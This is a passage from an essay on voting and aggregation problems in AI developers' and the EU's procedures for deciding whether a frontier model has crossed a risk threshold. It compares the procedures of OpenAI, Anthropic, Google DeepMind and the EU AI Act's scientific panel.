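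When a group votes on three options, the chair could have a lot of power by choosing which question to ask first. Suppose two of five members think the model has crossed the threshold, two want more research and one thinks it hasn't crossed. If the chair first asks whether the model has crossed, the answer is no by 3–2. The two who voted yes would presumably then prefer more research to a verdict of "not crossed", so research wins 4–1. If the chair first asks whether the evidence is good enough to decide now, the answer is yes by 3–2. The two who wanted more research may then feel unable to say "crossed", in which case the verdict is "not crossed".

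It is also unclear who has the final say on whether a model has crossed the threshold. In one passage of the framework, the group "determines" that a model has crossed and then "recommends" safeguards, which leadership may reject. Elsewhere, leadership makes "all final decisions", which presumably include the finding itself. If leadership can reject only the safeguards, the record will show that the model crossed the threshold and lacks the safeguards the group wanted. But if leadership can also change the finding, the record may show only "not crossed".

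The board's oversight has had some effect. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends a stronger check, removing leadership's ability to override the advisory group. On its own, this would change less than it seems to, because the chair would still decide for the group and leadership would still choose the chair.

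OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, repeats the Critical cybersecurity threshold almost word for word as its top tier for cyber offense, including the capitalized "OR". It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI makes decisions, but adds the board of OpenAI Ireland as overseer of systemic risk for EU purposes. It has no procedure for a disagreement between the two boards. It also says, as an example of past caution, that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. A future panel could cite that example as a precedent but wouldn't be required to follow it.

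These arrangements may not last, because OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about how risky a system is. A safety case usually supports one overall claim with several smaller ones, so its reviewers will also have to choose between judging the smaller claims and judging the overall claim.

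### Anthropic's approvers and reviewers

Anthropic makes its determinations in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in-house experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Nobody is required to count the dissenting views.

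The procedure doesn't cover a disagreement between the two executives. If both must approve a report, the more worried executive can block a finding that the model is below the threshold, but the less worried one can also block a finding that it has crossed. A unanimity rule is therefore cautious only if the safeguards apply until both executives agree to lift them.

If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also both explicitly approve the report, so either can veto it.

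The policy contains one real quota. The company must get an outside review when a report covers a model that the company concludes is over the research threshold and the report is also "significantly redacted". The second condition holds if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust thinks so. This is a premise-based procedure with a quota of one in four on the second condition.

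This procedure, like others of its kind, can produce a result that nobody believes is correct. Suppose the executives conclude that a model has crossed the threshold but consider the redactions minor, while the Trust considers the redactions serious but doubts that the model has crossed. Anthropic must then get the review, even though neither group thinks both conditions hold. That seems acceptable, because an unnecessary review does little harm. The first condition may be harder to apply, since it concerns a particular model, whereas Anthropic based its November finding on models it expected to build.

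Outside reviewers have no vote, but they have the clearest list of questions and leave the best public record of dissent. They must address whether the report has enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claim and why, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also assess the redactions, and they publish their answers. They may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and they then have 30 days to comment. Their criticism will therefore usually arrive after the executives have decided, though Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

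Anthropic may also divide a report among reviewers by expertise. One reviewer might then find the evidence on capabilities sound and another might approve the safeguards, without anyone being asked whether the overall conclusion follows. METR's main doubt about the February report was about such a link, between the model's capabilities and the risk it posed.

The same two executives also help decide what the threshold means. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments, but it can't check whether the company combined its experts' answers correctly, because there is no rule for combining them.

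In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind made corporate governance bodies responsible for approving its response to a dangerous capability. It named three internal councils as examples but did not specify whether one council's approval was enough.

### The EU's scientific panel

Article 90 of the EU's AI Act allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel needs reason to suspect one of two things:

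- **R:** the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU.
- **S:** the model meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

The test for an alert is therefore "R or S", and the two grounds can come apart. A small model trained on dangerous biology might pose a concrete risk without having the broad capabilities behind S. Conversely, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, even if nobody has identified a specific danger. Here is an invented panel of nine:

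| | R: concrete risk? | S: systemic-risk conditions? | Send an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | yes | no | **yes** |
| Three experts | no | yes | **yes** |
| Three experts | no | no | **no** |
| Majority | no, 3–6 | no, 3–6 | **yes, 6–3** |

The panel sends an alert if it votes on whether to send one, but not if it votes on each ground separately, even though two thirds of its members think it should. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 governs how the panel works, but changing the required majority would not remove the problem unless one expert's vote were enough. The two methods can give different results under any higher quota, up to unanimity.

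An alert must include the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. In this example, six experts support the alert, but no more than three agree on any one reason. The ground can also matter legally, because Article 52 lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk after an alert on the first ground. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, so an unclear alert wouldn't stop it from acting, but the AI Office would have to work out what the panel had found.

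The panel could vote on the alert as a whole and then report how many members supported each ground. This makes alerts more likely than voting on each ground separately would, which seems right because an alert allows the Commission to investigate, for example by requesting documents or evaluating the model, but does not itself restrict anyone. A needless alert therefore does much less harm than a needless halt to development, though the AI Office may take later alerts less seriously if many come to nothing.

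### When one person makes the final decision

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision. But a chief executive who hasn't studied the test logs has to rely on advisers, and somebody has to aggregate their views by condensing them into a memo. The impossibility theorems do allow a dictator, but only one who already has an answer to every question.

The way the memo does this can decide the outcome, even if the chief executive reasons perfectly. In the earlier example, the threshold requires both p and q, and of the seven advisers, three accept both conditions, two accept only p and two accept only q. Suppose each adviser is right about each condition 70 percent of the time, independently, and the chief executive knows this. Before reading the memo, the chief executive gives each condition a 50 percent chance, independent of the other, so the chance of a crossing is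 25 percent.

| What the memo reports | Chance of a crossing after reading it |
|---|---|
| Most advisers say "not crossed" | 15% |
| Three of the seven say "crossed" | 51% |
| Most accept p, and most accept q | 76% |
| Five of the seven accept p, and five accept q | 86% |

All four memos are accurate. The first makes a crossing look less likely than it did at the start, and the last makes it look very likely. A chief executive who imposes safeguards when a crossing is more likely than not would impose them after every memo except the first. One who acts on a 10 percent chance would impose them after all four, so a cautious decision-maker's choice depends less on the form of the memo.

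The first two memos don't report how many advisers came close to saying "crossed". All four who said "not crossed" accepted one of the two conditions, but counting verdicts treats them the same as advisers who rejected both. The exact percentages depend on assuming that the advisers make errors independently, and they would be closer together if everyone had relied on the same misleading test.

A memo that reports only that most advisers say "not crossed" gives the chief executive no obvious reason to ask for more detail, because it doesn't show that each condition has five supporters. Anthropic's executives are better placed in this respect, because they receive the whole report with the internal criticism. OpenAI's advisory group must give leadership a rationale with its recommendation, but that rationale may describe only the winning side's reasons. Sending the decision-maker each adviser's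 answer on each condition would solve this, and for a group of seven the answers fit in one small table.

### When the advisers reach a consensus

If the advisers talk until they give the same answer to every question, the choice of voting rule doesn't matter, because every sensible rule gives the same result. But groups often call something a consensus when the last person to object has stopped objecting without being persuaded.

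Suppose that happens in the three-member case, where one panelist accepts both conditions, one only p and one only q. If the chair raises p and then q, the lone dissenter gives way each time, and the group reaches a consensus on both conditions, which implies "crossed". If the chair instead starts by asking whether the model has crossed the threshold, the one panelist who thinks so gives way, and the consensus is "not crossed". No one changes their mind in either version, so the group has in effect taken majority votes on whichever questions the chair chose to raise.

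A fallback rule for when members fail to agree can shape even a real discussion, whether or not the group ever uses it. If safeguards apply until the group agrees to lift them, members who favor safeguards can refuse to agree. If a release goes ahead unless the group agrees to stop it, members who favor release can do the same. If the chair decides when talks fail, members who know the chair agrees with them have little reason to compromise.

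Discussion can still improve the panel's answers, for example by revealing that a member's doubt about q rests on a misread log. To find out whether an agreement is real, the panel could have each member write down their answers privately before and after the discussion. If the later answers match on the conditions as well as the verdict, the voting rule doesn't matter, but if only the verdicts match, the panel still has to decide what reasons to give.

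### What a written procedure has to settle

A developer that wanted to write these rules down would first have to decide on the questions, preferably before anyone tests the model. A detailed list makes conflicts with the overall verdict more likely, and a list written early may miss a route to the threshold that nobody foresaw. For open-ended thresholds, such as OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, the panel could add a final question about whether the model crosses the threshold in some unlisted way, but members could use that question to get the verdict they want.

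The order of the questions also matters. Voting on the conditions first makes panelists consider the text before they commit to a verdict, while voting on the verdict first records overall impressions that a checklist might suppress. Putting all the questions on a single written ballot prevents the chair from using the order to steer the group, but panelists then can't learn from the discussion of one condition before voting on the next.

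Choosing a quota means trading off missed crossings against false alarms, and the effect also depends on the attendance rules. On a panel of seven with a quorum of four, a majority of those present can be three people, who may not include the panel's only specialist on hardened systems. Requiring four votes regardless of attendance prevents three people from deciding, but every absence then counts against the motion. If the motion is "the model has crossed", absences make safeguards less likely. The developer could instead require four votes for "not crossed" and apply the safeguards otherwise, though this would cause some unnecessary delays.

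The developer must also choose between a derived verdict, which most of the panel may reject, and a voted one, whose reasons the panel may not agree on. One compromise is to derive the verdict and, if most members reject it, have the panel reconsider the conditions once, keeping safeguards in place in the meantime. This could catch a mistake or a badly worded condition, but it gives members a second chance to vote strategically.

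Publishing the split shows outsiders which condition was in doubt, but may expose members to pressure. Removing their names reduces this risk but makes it impossible to check whether a particular member's judgments tend to be right. The details could occasionally help an attacker, for instance by revealing which kind of system a model nearly broke. In that case, the developer could give the full table to its board and outside reviewers and publish only the counts.

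The procedure should also cover what happens when an executive disagrees with the panel. The developer could require the executive to name the condition they would answer differently and explain why. This would slow decisions, which is a problem when a danger is developing quickly. OpenAI's framework already has a fast track for such cases. A developer could let one executive impose safeguards immediately but require the panel's recorded answers before anyone lifts them. This would sometimes delay a harmless model because one person was worried.
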